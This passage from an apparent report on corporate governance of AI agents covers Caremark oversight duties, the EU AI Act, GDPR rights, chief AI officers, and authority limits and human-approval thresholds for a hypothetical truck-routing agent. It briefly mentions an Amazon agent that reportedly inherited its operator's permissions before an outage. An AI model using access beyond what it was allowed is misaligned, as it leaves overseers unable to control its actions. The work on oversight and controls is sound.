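Shareholders usually enforce this duty through a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The board normally decides whether a company should sue, so shareholders who want to bypass it must give specific reasons why its members cannot decide impartially. For instance, most of them may face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves.

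The main test comes from the 1996 *Caremark* decision, which the Delaware Supreme Court endorsed in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors can be liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting risks to the board. They can also be liable if they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it and so missed problems that needed their attention, or if they ignored its warnings. The distributor's directors might fail the first part of the test if they had arranged no reports on food safety. They might fail the second if they learned every quarter that the agent's reroutes were making food unsafe and knowingly did nothing.

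In both situations, shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Even gross negligence is not enough. The distinction matters because Delaware lets companies shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. William Allen, the judge who wrote *Caremark*, called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on (*Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

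*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier for an oversight claim against directors to survive dismissal. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries led to three deaths and a total recall. Managers ran a food safety programme, but the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the subject. According to The Texas Lawbook, a lower court dismissed the case because the complaint amounted to a charge that oversight was ineffective, not absent. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so its directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it.

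Marchand's claim went to trial in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described it as the first trial of a *Caremark* claim and the directors as very likely to win, although their evidence about the company's reporting system had met with some skepticism from the court. No report of a ruling had appeared by early December.

Officers have a similar but narrower duty. In 2023 a Delaware court held that officers owe a duty of oversight within the areas they run. McDonald's shareholders had brought the case, accusing the company's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. If the distributor's head of logistics counts as an officer, that person would have to pass on a serious warning about rerouted food. A chief AI officer might have the same duty for AI systems across the firm. The engineers and the night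 supervisor probably would not have it, even though they know more about the agent.

### Whether AI changes the standard

Pierluigi Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, argues that AI leaves this legal standard unchanged but changes the evidence of whether directors met it. Directors must know where the firm relies on AI for important risks, make someone responsible for it, and review its performance, but they do not have to understand a model's internal workings or guarantee that it makes no mistakes. They may rely on experts and vendors in good faith, but not blindly.

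Much of Matera's argument concerns AI that determines what a board sees, such as software that screens complaints or looks for breaches of the law. If the software misses a problem, the directors cannot have consciously ignored a warning they never received. But they may have received signs that the monitoring was failing. Suppose the distributor uses AI to flag chilled loads at risk, and the number of flags drops from 40 a month to four while customers' complaints about spoiled food double. The complaints suggest that the software is missing problems, although the drop in flags alone could look like good news. Matera calls such signs "second-order red flags" and includes a model's declining accuracy, unexplained stability in its alerts, and disagreement between its results and those of regulators or whistleblowers.

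In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Matera writes that AI can become mission critical when a firm depends on it to comply with the law or run its core operations. Minutes, performance reviews and documented tests then become important evidence of good faith. They could help either side, because a detailed record may show directors asking good questions or repeatedly receiving the same warning.

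He is probably right that the standard is unchanged, since nothing in *Caremark* depends on what kind of system produces the board's information. However, that standard already protects directors who make an honest but poor attempt at oversight. If opaque software makes it harder to show that directors knew about a problem, they will be harder to hold accountable under an unchanged standard.

### The Boeing dismissal

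In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 at about 15,000 feet. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that workers had removed the plug's bolts to repair a defect, failed to put them back, and made no record of the removal. Shareholders sued, arguing that the board had ignored dozens of warnings about manufacturing. Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August 2026.

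Boeing's board had strong evidence that it had tried to oversee safety. An earlier oversight suit, over two crashes that killed 346 people, had survived a motion to dismiss and ended in a $237.5 million settlement. As part of the settlement, Boeing created a safety committee, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting. The shareholders used these meetings against the directors, filling 95 pages with problems that had appeared in the board's reports. Zurn objected that this treated thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

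She rejected the supposed red flags for several reasons. Many concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce. Delaware courts give directors wide discretion over such risks, but no discretion to break the law knowingly. Other warnings, such as reports of debris left in aircraft, were not shown to be connected to the accident. The board knew that regulators had opened formal actions against Boeing, but the shareholders did not show that it knew whether any of those actions concerned records of removed parts.

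Her treatment of "stamping" is the most relevant to opaque systems. Boeing's employees stamp a record to certify that they have completed a required step or inspection. The board received reports that incorrect stamping had remained steady from 2021 to 2023 and that efforts to fix it had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". These reports resemble Matera's second-order red flag because they suggested that one of Boeing's controls was unreliable. Zurn held that they did not require the board to act, since managers were investigating the causes, training staff and simplifying instructions.

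By that reasoning, the distributor's directors would be fairly safe if they received regular reports that the agent was spoiling food and that the engineers were working on it. They would be safer still if the losses were purely commercial. Risking $400,000 of fish to save $6,000 is a business judgment, even if the distributor repeatedly makes it badly. But US food safety rules require companies to keep chilled food at a safe temperature in transit. If reports showed that the agent repeatedly broke those rules and the directors deliberately left it running, shareholders would have a much stronger case.

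Under the ruling, the board's vague knowledge of the regulators' actions helped to protect it, whereas a report that named the missing removal records might have counted against it. *Caremark* requires a reporting system, so directors cannot simply choose ignorance, but a system that produces vague reports can still satisfy the test.

In September 2025, however, a Delaware court refused to dismiss most of a case against former directors and officers of Teligent, a bankrupt drug company, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. The defendants had allegedly failed to set up and maintain systems for overseeing compliance with drug regulations. The administrator of Teligent's bankruptcy plan brought the case on the company's behalf, and so did not have to persuade a court to bypass the board.

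No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported in June that there was still no final decision, and none appears to have followed by early December. A federal court in California may test such a claim. Shareholders sued Alphabet's directors there in November, accusing them of ignoring warnings that the company was unlawfully training AI on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. That case concerns how Alphabet builds its AI, so it may settle little about companies that use agents to run their operations.

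### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

Contract law and the duty of oversight mostly determine who pays after a loss. The EU AI Act instead requires some deployers to supervise their systems and keep records before anything goes wrong. Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, many of which are used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III.

A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data suits the system's purpose. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents. If it controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months. Before using such a system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their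 representatives. A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

People can also demand an explanation when a deployer uses a system listed in Annex III to make a decision that significantly harms their interests. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not cover critical infrastructure systems.

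These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. A system on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so a firm that buys an agent in 2027 may be able to use it for some time without taking on these duties.

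Most operational decisions will remain outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Annex III of the Act covers AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors or evaluates their performance. It also covers safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

| What the system does | On the Annex III list? |
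|---|---|
| Chooses a truck's route by cost and delay | No |
| Decides how much stock to order | No |
| Divides scarce goods between regions | No |
| Gives the best loads to the most punctual drivers | Yes, as task allocation based on behaviour |
| Changes the settings of a cloud service | Usually not, unless it is a safety component |
| Monitors water pressure to protect a supply network | Yes, as a safety component |

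The salmon agent falls outside the list even though it sends trucks onto public roads, because a system that chooses one company's route is not a safety component of road traffic management. It could fall within the list if it also compared punctuality records to choose which driver got each load, because it would then be allocating tasks based on individual behaviour. Choosing the nearest driver with enough legal driving hours left would probably not count, although a regulator might disagree if the system also scored drivers.

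Where the Act does apply, it could also affect directors' liability. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that it unsettles courts' reasons for deferring to directors' judgment. Zurn's distinction suggests one way this could happen. Poor supervision of a system that allocates work is now largely a business risk, but once the law requires trained supervisors and logs, a board that knowingly does without them lets the company break the law.

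### Drivers' right to an explanation

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives individuals rights over some automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions a company makes solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. People can also request meaningful information about the logic involved.

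Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought cases under these rules in Amsterdam. Some had lost their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that specialist employees had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 a district court accepted this. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that the human involvement in several of the dismissals was little more than symbolic, and that Uber had not shown that the reviewers had any real influence on the outcome. A company therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee confirm the software's decision.

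The court also held that automated systems for everyday decisions about allocating rides and setting fares could significantly affect drivers, because they help determine what drivers earn. Ola used a fraud probability score and an earnings profile in allocating rides. The court ordered the companies to explain how such systems worked and did not accept trade secrets as a reason for refusing altogether. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not fully complied with the order about the dismissals and set penalties of €584,000.

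In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court held that a company must explain, in a form the person can understand, how it used their data to reach an automated decision, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. One acceptable way to explain a decision might be to show how different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does. For instance, a driver might learn that with two fewer late deliveries, the system would have offered them a better load.

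The EU's Platform Work Directive sets stricter rules for companies that organise work through apps. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. A food distributor with its own trucks is unlikely to count as such a platform, but the GDPR still protects its drivers. If the distributor's agent took a valuable load away from a driver because of a low score, and such decisions significantly reduced the driver's pay, the driver could demand an explanation. The company that bought the salmon has no such right under the GDPR, which protects only individuals' data. Unless its contract promises an explanation, that company may have to sue to find out why the truck went south.

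## Named owners and chief AI officers

A court can make a company pay for a loss, but the company still has to decide which employee must explain it. Proposals for overseeing AI inside companies usually start with a named owner, one employee who answers for a given AI system. The proposals differ on how senior the owner should be, and on whether the owner should run the affected business or specialise in AI.

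### Proposals for a single owner

In their 2013 book *Big Data*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier called for a new profession of "algorithmists", who would review the predictions that organisations draw from large data sets. Some would work independently. Others would work inside a company, check its analyses before managers relied on them, and hear complaints from people who believed an analysis had harmed them. These in-house algorithmists were supposed to look after those people's interests as well as the employer's, which would be hard for someone the employer pays.

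Later proposals put more weight on control of the system. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) sets out an "hourglass model", in which demands from law, ethical guidelines and the public pass through a company's own policies, the narrow middle of the glass, to its individual AI systems. A head of AI coordinates AI use across the company. Each system has an AI system owner, who oversees it from development to retirement, and each model or formula inside it has an algorithm owner. All of them need enough knowledge to weigh risks against rewards, and enough authority and resources to act.

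At the distributor, one person would own the routing agent and another might own its cost formula. The agent's owner would have to make sure that the company monitored the quality of incoming data, set alarm thresholds and decided who would respond to alarms. An alarm for missing weather data would have shown that night whether the heat forecast was arriving. The formula's owner would have to study how the formula affected the whole system, and might have noticed that it left out heat. But each owner might instead have assumed that the other was responsible for spoilage. Under the model, the owners must cooperate, but its definitions of their posts do not specify who decides when they disagree.

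Mäntymäki and colleagues also expect limited harm from industrial systems that do not directly affect individuals or the environment. A company could easily put a routing agent in that group and give it a light assessment. The researchers developed the model with businesses and tested it with a large Finnish financial company, but they do not report whether it reduced failures there.

*Artificial Intelligence on Trial* (2025) proposes an "Ultimate AI Accountability Owner", who bears final accountability for what a system does without necessarily having built or run it. In one example, a trading firm's head of quantitative strategies understands the algorithms but cannot stop them. Under the proposal, the chief investment officer would approve risk assessments before launch, have the power to halt any algorithm in real time, and report to the chief executive and a board committee. This officer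 would have both the knowledge and the authority to act, but would also answer for the portfolio's performance, and so would have to explain the lost profit after stopping a risky but profitable algorithm.

When a vendor supplies the system, vendor and customer would each appoint an owner. After a failure, the vendor's owner would order an outside audit if the fault lay in the model or its data, and the customer's owner would investigate if it lay in how the customer had used the system. This rule can't be applied in the salmon case, because nobody knows whether the forecast went missing or the agent gave it little weight. It would be safer for one agreed owner to open every inquiry and determine the cause later.

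Trax Tech's *AI Governance and Compliance Roles Emerge in Supply Chain Operations*, a blog post by a software seller, describes similar roles for supply chains. One is an "AI risk auditor" who questions automated forecasts and sourcing choices, checks them against known constraints, and looks for signs that a model is getting worse. A good auditor might have discovered that the reroutes were losing money on average. The other roles are an ethics director, a compliance officer and an accountability officer. If a distributor hired all four, each could say that the salmon was someone else's responsibility. The post names no company that employs a risk auditor, so it is better evidence of the roles vendors expect to sell to than of the roles companies have.

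| Post | Main job | Powers | Reports to | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system owner | Oversee one system throughout its life | Enough authority and resources to correct it | Not stated | That system |
| Algorithm owner | Oversee one model or formula | The same, for the model or formula | Not stated | That model or formula |
| Ultimate AI Accountability Owner | Approve a system and oversee its use | Refuse launch, halt the system | Chief executive and a board committee | The system's outcomes |
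| Chief AI officer | Set AI strategy and spread the use of AI | Often the AI budget | Often the chief executive or board | Varies by company |
| AI risk auditor | Check automated decisions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### The case for a chief AI officer

A named owner is responsible for one AI system. Schmitt (2024), in *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite*, asks when a company also needs an executive responsible for all of them. Companies adopted cloud computing and the internet without adding a lasting executive role, because those technologies followed instructions that people had specified. AI systems make judgments that nobody specified in advance, their training matters as much as how staff use them, and their performance can change after launch. Schmitt argues that existing executives can each handle one of these features, but not all of them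 together.

The first difficulty is that nobody has authority over the whole decision to launch the routing agent. The head of technology connects it to other software, the head of data supplies its forecasts, the lawyers worry about the delivery contract, and the head of logistics runs the trucks, so each has a claim to part of the decision. Schmitt expects such decisions to stall or go to whichever executive acts first.

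Costs can also fall outside the department that uses the system. Suppose the agent makes 100 reroutes that save $6,000 each, and two of the loads spoil. The company saves $600,000 but loses $800,000 of fish. If the savings count towards the logistics budget and the losses count against a claims budget, the head of logistics can report a good year and has little reason to pay for better checks.

AI systems also need regular monitoring and replacement, and someone has to decide which projects come first. An executive with another full-time job can make time for this only by neglecting other work.

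Schmitt sees advantages in adding AI to an existing executive's duties. That person already has authority and working relationships, and the company avoids infighting over a new post. Schmitt thinks this works while a firm's use of AI is limited, but later leads to slow responses, a shortage of the right skills and confusion about who is responsible for what. A dedicated officer helps only if they have a seat on the top management team, a budget and formal decision-making rights, because otherwise they are another person with only partial authority over AI.

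The argument about jurisdiction is the most convincing. The cost argument is weaker because the distributor could charge spoiled cargo to the logistics budget. The IBM Institute for Business Value suggests a broader remedy, tying at least 30% of top executives' pay to results they share, such as margins and customer trust. Neither step requires a new executive. It is also not clear that companies appoint AI executives because they need accountability. In Schmitt's analysis of US firms, large companies, technology companies and those that already had a chief data or digital officer were more likely to appoint one. Companies in regulated industries were not more likely to do so after controlling for size and whether they were technology firms.

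### The case for the head of the business

IBM's researchers recommend that companies appoint a chief AI officer, who would control priorities, standards and funding for AI but would not own business results. The heads of the business units would stay accountable for what happened in their units. The researchers also advise companies to let AI make more decisions only where a named business leader is accountable.

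This is persuasive in the salmon case. The head of logistics knows that fish spoils, can change the drivers' instructions and the contracts with carriers, and takes credit when the agent saves money. If a chief AI officer had to answer for the spoiled load, the logistics staff could treat the agent as someone else's responsibility. Schmitt's own theory also supports this conclusion for a small user of AI, since it does not apply where AI stays within a single function. A distributor whose only agent reroutes trucks does not need another executive. The case for one is stronger if the distributor also has agents that buy stock, divide it between regions and schedule staff, because an agent that saves money in one department may then cause a shortage in another.

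Managers have long used responsibility charts to settle such questions. These usually list who does each task, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. McDaniel (2026), a supply-chain adviser at the research firm Gartner, argues that AI can now do the task but that a human must remain accountable, because software cannot stand before a board and explain a failure. As an example, he writes that Amazon blamed December's outage on the supervisors who had allowed the agent's code into production. In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. The people who approve code and the people who set permissions may well be different, so a chart with a single box marked "accountable" can obscure which of them was responsible for a failure.

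A more useful chart separates the tasks. Here is one for the refrigerated load.

| Task | On the night of the loss | With the head of logistics as named owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | Engineers, by writing the cost formula | Head of logistics, who approves the formula and the value it puts on spoiled cargo |
| Grants permissions | Managers, for every load at once | Head of logistics, within company-wide rules |
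| Watches the agent | One night supervisor, with no warning about heat | Night supervisor, who gets an alert when a chilled load changes route |
| Can stop the agent | The distributor never settled this | Night supervisor, without asking first, and the head of logistics |
| Answers afterwards | Nobody | Head of logistics, to the chief executive and the buyer |

The head of logistics can delegate monitoring of the agent but remains accountable for its decisions. The night supervisor must be able to stop the agent without having to justify every late delivery that results, or the power will be unusable in practice. The engineers and the vendor still have to supply the facts, so their duties to the owner should be written into their job descriptions and the vendor's contract.

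The chart's weak point is its first row, since the head of logistics may not be able to read the formula. The engineers could instead present cases, such as a truck that would save $6,000 by carrying a $400,000 load of fish along a road where the temperature will reach 38°C. Someone who knows the business can tell at once that the truck should not take that road. This would give one person both the understanding and the duty to answer that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci ask for.

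### Lessons from data protection and banking

Two European regimes have already tried to make individuals inside companies responsible for oversight, in nearly opposite ways.

The GDPR requires public bodies, and companies whose core business involves monitoring people or using sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. This officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it follows the law, deals with the regulator, and reports to the highest level of management. The organisation must give the officer adequate resources, and may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU's highest court held that a data protection officer may not also hold a post that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, since the officer would then be checking their own decisions.

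A data protection officer is free to object but generally cannot overrule management, and the organisation, not the officer, is responsible for breaches. There is only partial evidence on whether this arrangement works. In 2023, data protection authorities across Europe collected more than 17,000 replies from organisations and their officers. The European Data Protection Board reported in January 2024 that most of the officers had the skills they needed and took no instructions on how to do the job, but some lacked resources, had conflicting duties or rarely reported to top management. The survey examined working conditions, so it cannot show whether companies with an officer misuse less data.

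The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, focuses on making individual managers answerable for failures in their areas. Parliament created it after an inquiry into the financial crisis found that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and each bank keeps a map showing how these fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager, but they must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

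A failure at the bank TSB shows how this can work when a supplier runs the technology. In 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure the bank properly supervised the supplier, which belonged to the same group. The failure was technically complicated and many people contributed to it, but Abarca had to answer specifically for how he had checked that the supplier was ready.

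In a 2020 review, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority reported that the great majority of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the regulator was assessing its own rules by asking the firms it supervises. Fines on individual managers have been rare, which could mean that managers behave well or that cases are hard to prove. The regime also took effect at all the large UK banks at once, so researchers have no similar banks without it to compare them with.

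The distributor could borrow from both, but probably not for the same person. The head of logistics resembles a senior manager, who has a defined area of responsibility and a defence if they took reasonable steps. Whoever reviews the agent needs the data protection officer's freedom from instructions. Giving both roles to one employee would protect that person from the consequences of decisions they were supposed to answer for.

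### How many companies have a chief AI officer

IBM announced in May 2026 that 76% of surveyed organisations had a chief AI officer, "up from 26% a year ago". The two figures come from different surveys. The 26% comes from IBM Institute for Business Value's *Chief AI Officers cut through complexity to create new paths to value*, for which researchers approached more than 2,300 organisations in early 2025, looking for AI officers to question. The 76% comes from IBM's 2026 survey of chief executives, whose organisations had a median revenue of $5.8 billion and nearly four in five of which were listed on a stock exchange. The earlier study covered 22 geographies and the later one 33, and nothing in IBM's account of its methods suggests that the two followed the same companies.

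Estimates of how many organisations have a chief AI officer can vary widely between surveys. Fortune (2025) reported that an Amazon Web Services survey of 3,739 senior IT decision-makers found one at 60% of organisations. IBM found 26% in the same year. The rise to 76% is 50 percentage points when measured from IBM's figure, but 16 when measured from Amazon's.

Schmitt's census, now updated to August 2026, counts far fewer. Using databases of directors and senior managers, it found 258 organisations worldwide with a chief-level AI executive. About half had a dedicated chief AI officer, and the others combined AI with another field, as in "chief data and AI officer". IBM's figure of 76% of 2,000 organisations would be 1,520, almost six times the census's worldwide total. The databases mainly cover listed companies and large private ones, much like IBM's sample, so the absence of small firms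 cannot explain the gap. Some appointments may be missing from the databases. More importantly, the census counts only job titles that mention AI, while a chief executive filling in a survey may count whoever leads the work. Gartner (2024) had reported that most boards wanted an AI leader but did not want to enlarge the top team, which would leave people leading AI work without the title.

The chief AI officer post is certainly spreading, since Schmitt counted only 29 in 2022. But IBM's figures do not show that the post became nearly three times as common in a year.

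In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm BCG that included 640 chief executives, 72% of the chief executives called themselves the main decision-maker on AI, twice the share of the year before, and half believed that their jobs depended on getting AI right. Their companies can still have an AI officer, because a chief executive can choose the strategy and leave the rest to someone else. But this is little help to the salmon's buyer, since a chief executive who decides how much to spend on AI may never have heard that an agent can reroute any load at night. None of these surveys gives the share of AI systems that have a named owner with the power to stop them, which would be more useful.

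### Whether the posts prevent failures

No published study appears to link any of these posts to fewer failures or to better handling of them. *Artificial Intelligence on Trial* is a conceptual proposal that reviews well-known past cases and leaves field tests to later research. Schmitt lists the effect on risk incidents among the unanswered research questions.

IBM's 2025 study reported that organisations with a chief AI officer earned a 10% higher return on their AI spending, and its *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer* put the advantage at 5% in 2026. Both figures could reflect the kind of company that appoints an AI officer, and IBM's researchers say that their 2026 findings do not establish causes. A return on AI spending might also leave out the loss of the salmon, if the company recorded the $6,000 as a saving from AI and the $400,000 as an insurance matter.

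A proper test would compare the change in failures after a company appoints an officer with the change at similar companies that appointed none. Counts of reported incidents would be misleading, because they may rise when a good officer finds problems that nobody used to notice and fall when a bad one discourages staff from reporting them. Customers' claims and insured losses would be better measures, because the officer has less control over them.

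### Power, staff and conflicts of interest

Without evidence about results, the objections to these posts have to be judged on how companies set them up.

The most serious concern about named owners is that they will become scapegoats, or "moral crumple zones", blamed for decisions they had little power to change. *Artificial Intelligence on Trial* concedes that technical staff without authority would be ineffective owners, and that fear of liability may drive good candidates away. It suggests legal protection for organisations that make an honest effort. Chief AI officers often lack power too. In IBM's 2025 survey, only 61% controlled the AI budget and 57% reported to the chief executive or the board. In Schmitt's census, only 10% of the terms served by dedicated chief AI officers carried board-level seniority. An officer may still owe the company a legal duty of oversight, whatever the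 budget. A board can check whether an owner has enough authority by asking whether they have ever delayed a launch or withdrawn an agent's permission, and what happened next.

An owner with full powers can still lack the time to use them. Some of the firms that Elsayed and Jones interviewed have thousands of agents. Spending one hour a year on each of 2,000 agents would take a chief AI officer a full working year. This is a strong reason to spread ownership among the people who run each business, and to give the central officer enough staff to check that every agent has an owner.

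An owner may also leave before a decision they approved causes harm. Schmitt estimates that half of dedicated chief AI officers stay for at least 37 months and 74% for at least two years, which contradicts press reports that the job usually disappears within two years. But the decision that ruined the salmon was made months before the truck left the depot, and another company's might be years old. An owner's successor should therefore have to review and accept each agent's permissions, since they could otherwise truthfully say that someone else approved them.

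The conflict between promoting AI and policing it is harder to fix. Officers surveyed for IBM's *CAIOs Key to AI Success* (2025) said their companies had created the post mainly to set AI strategy and speed up adoption. Putting AI into use was a primary responsibility for 48% of them, and 68% said they started projects even if they could not measure the effects. Schmitt searched 141 announcements of new AI executives for words about their duties. Words about creating value appeared in 83% and words about governance and risk in 23%. The search favored value because it counted "customer" and "product" as value words, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

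Under the standard that EU courts apply to data protection officers, an executive who chooses what AI a company uses and how should not also check it. *Artificial Intelligence on Trial* suggests separating the owner's role from performance evaluation. That would reduce the temptation to overlook risks, but it would also remove an obvious way to hold the owner to account. It makes more sense for the chief AI officer to promote AI and write the rules, and for people outside that officer's control, such as internal audit, to check the AI.

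Reviewers can be vulnerable as well. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. The company said that they had broken policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A company can reduce suspicion on both sides by agreeing on the rules before any dispute. The distributor's contract with a reviewer could bar managers from dismissing the reviewer for an unwelcome finding, require board approval for any dismissal, and specify which information the reviewer may share with outsiders.

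## Limits on what the system may do, and human approval

The head of logistics cannot watch every truck, so owning the routing agent mostly means deciding beforehand what it may do alone. An instruction such as "deliver on time at the lowest cost" sets a goal but doesn't limit what the agent may do to reach it. The distributor therefore needs authority limits, which are fixed bounds on what a system may do without a person's approval. It also needs human approval steps, where the system must wait for someone to accept or reject its proposal.

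### Turning a goal into limits

Spending caps are the most familiar limit, and they cut costs in the simulated supply chains. A spending cap would not have saved the salmon, because the southern road was the cheaper option. The distributor's greater risk was losing cargo rather than overspending, so it needed a cap on the value of any load the agent could move without human approval.

| Limit | Rule for the routing agent | Would it have stopped the reroute? |
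|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | May add up to $2,000 to a trip's cost | No, because the agent predicted a saving |
| Cap on cargo value | May reroute loads worth up to $100,000 | Yes |
| Volume cap | May make 20 reroutes a night | Only if it had already made 20 |
| Permitted routes | May not send chilled food on the southern road in summer | Yes |
| Temperature rule | May send chilled food only where the forecast is below 32°C | Yes, if a missing forecast also blocks the route |
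| Narrow access rights | Can change routes only for unrefrigerated trucks | Yes |
| Reversible actions first | Must keep to the original road until the last exit before the closure | Not by itself, but a dispatcher would have had time to look |
| Stop control | Night supervisor can suspend the agent | Only if somebody had noticed the danger |

Banning the southern road all summer is crude, but it works even when the weather feed is down. The temperature rule would let the agent use the road on a cool night, but it depends on a forecast that may not have arrived.

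The cap on cargo value would have worked even if nobody at the distributor had thought about heat. A "variance trigger" might have too. It holds any unusual output, such as a route that bypasses a regional hub, for a person to check. SupplyChainBrain's *How Supply Chains Can Responsibly Implement Agentic AI at Scale* recommends this as the first safeguard to build. It also advises firms to give a model more authority each time it meets an accuracy target. The author works for a consultancy and gives no results from firms that have tried these measures, but the trigger makes sense because it doesn't require firms to list everything that could go wrong.

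A limit on single decisions can fail when many decisions add up. Ten loads worth $90,000 each would all fall under the $100,000 cap, but sending them all down one hot road would risk $900,000. The distributor would also need a cap on the total value it has on any one road.

Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits, because the model may misread or fail to follow a limit that exists only in its instructions. If engineers build the limit into the dispatch system, that system can reject a forbidden route whatever the agent sends. The agent's access rights also need to be restricted, since an agent that inherits its operator's permissions, as Amazon's reportedly did before the December outage, has the same access as the operator.

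A company that can stop an agent also needs a plan for what happens next. Switching the agent off at three in the morning would have left the salmon on the southern road, because the driver already had the new route. The distributor could plan to send every truck back to the last route a person approved, where that is still possible, whenever the agent is stopped. The night supervisor would need authority to stop it without phoning anyone. Some systems act too fast for a supervisor to intervene. In *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) distinguishes slow systems, which people can adjust from a dashboard, from fast ones, which need automatic alarms and containment until someone can fix the model.

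### Which decisions to refer

A person's time costs money, so the firm needs a rule for when to ask. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, L the loss that catching the error would prevent, d the chance that a reviewer catches it, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the firm still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, and it pays for the review. Referring the decision is worthwhile when

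p × L > (1 − d) × p × L + c, which simplifies to d × p × L > c.

Suppose 0.5% of decisions are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and a review costs $5. Decisions should then go to a person when they put more than $5 ÷ (0.6 × 0.005), or about $1,667, at risk. Catching the salmon error would have saved $394,000, which is the value of the fish minus the $6,000 gained by rerouting, so a review of that reroute was worth about $1,180 on average.

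The rule so far leaves out the cost of waiting. If a dispatcher takes 15 minutes to answer and the delay costs an average of $300, the total cost of asking is $305 and the threshold rises to about $102,000. Dispatchers will also reject some good reroutes. If they reject 5% and lose a $6,000 saving each time, that adds nearly another $300, raising the threshold to about $201,000. The salmon still qualifies, but on these figures the $100,000 cap in the table is too strict.

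### When the error rate is unknown or errors come together

Nobody knows p for a new agent, but the distributor can calculate the value of p below which a review costs more than it saves. For the salmon, that value is about one error in 390 reroutes, counting the costs of delay and mistaken rejections.

To show that an agent is this reliable, the distributor would need around 1,170 consecutive checked reroutes without a mistake. According to Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, the number of consecutive error-free checks needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the error rate in question. The reroutes would also have to be of a similar kind, because successful deliveries of canned soup are little evidence that the agent can handle fish.

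Until then, it is safer to assume that the agent is unreliable. Lijo models a worker who decides how long to check AI drafts, where finding an error takes five minutes on average. A worker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are loses an average of up to 33.5 minutes a task, including time lost later to missed errors, compared with only seven minutes for one who believes that they are ten times more common.

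The rule also assumes that errors occur independently. Suppose 40 trucks carry chilled loads worth $1,500 each, below the original $1,667 threshold. If the weather feed fails one night in 200 and the system sends all 40 trucks south, the average error rate is still 0.5%, but the firm loses $60,000 in one night. Referring the 40 reroutes to a person as a group would save $180 on average and might cost as little as $5. The dispatch system should therefore alert someone when many trucks change course for the same reason.

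The agent and the reviewer can also make the same mistake. A dispatcher whose screen shows only the $6,000 saving and the new arrival time is unlikely to think about heat. If d falls from 60% to 5%, the review of the salmon is worth about $99, which is less than the cost of the delay, even though the load is worth $400,000.

### The staffing sum

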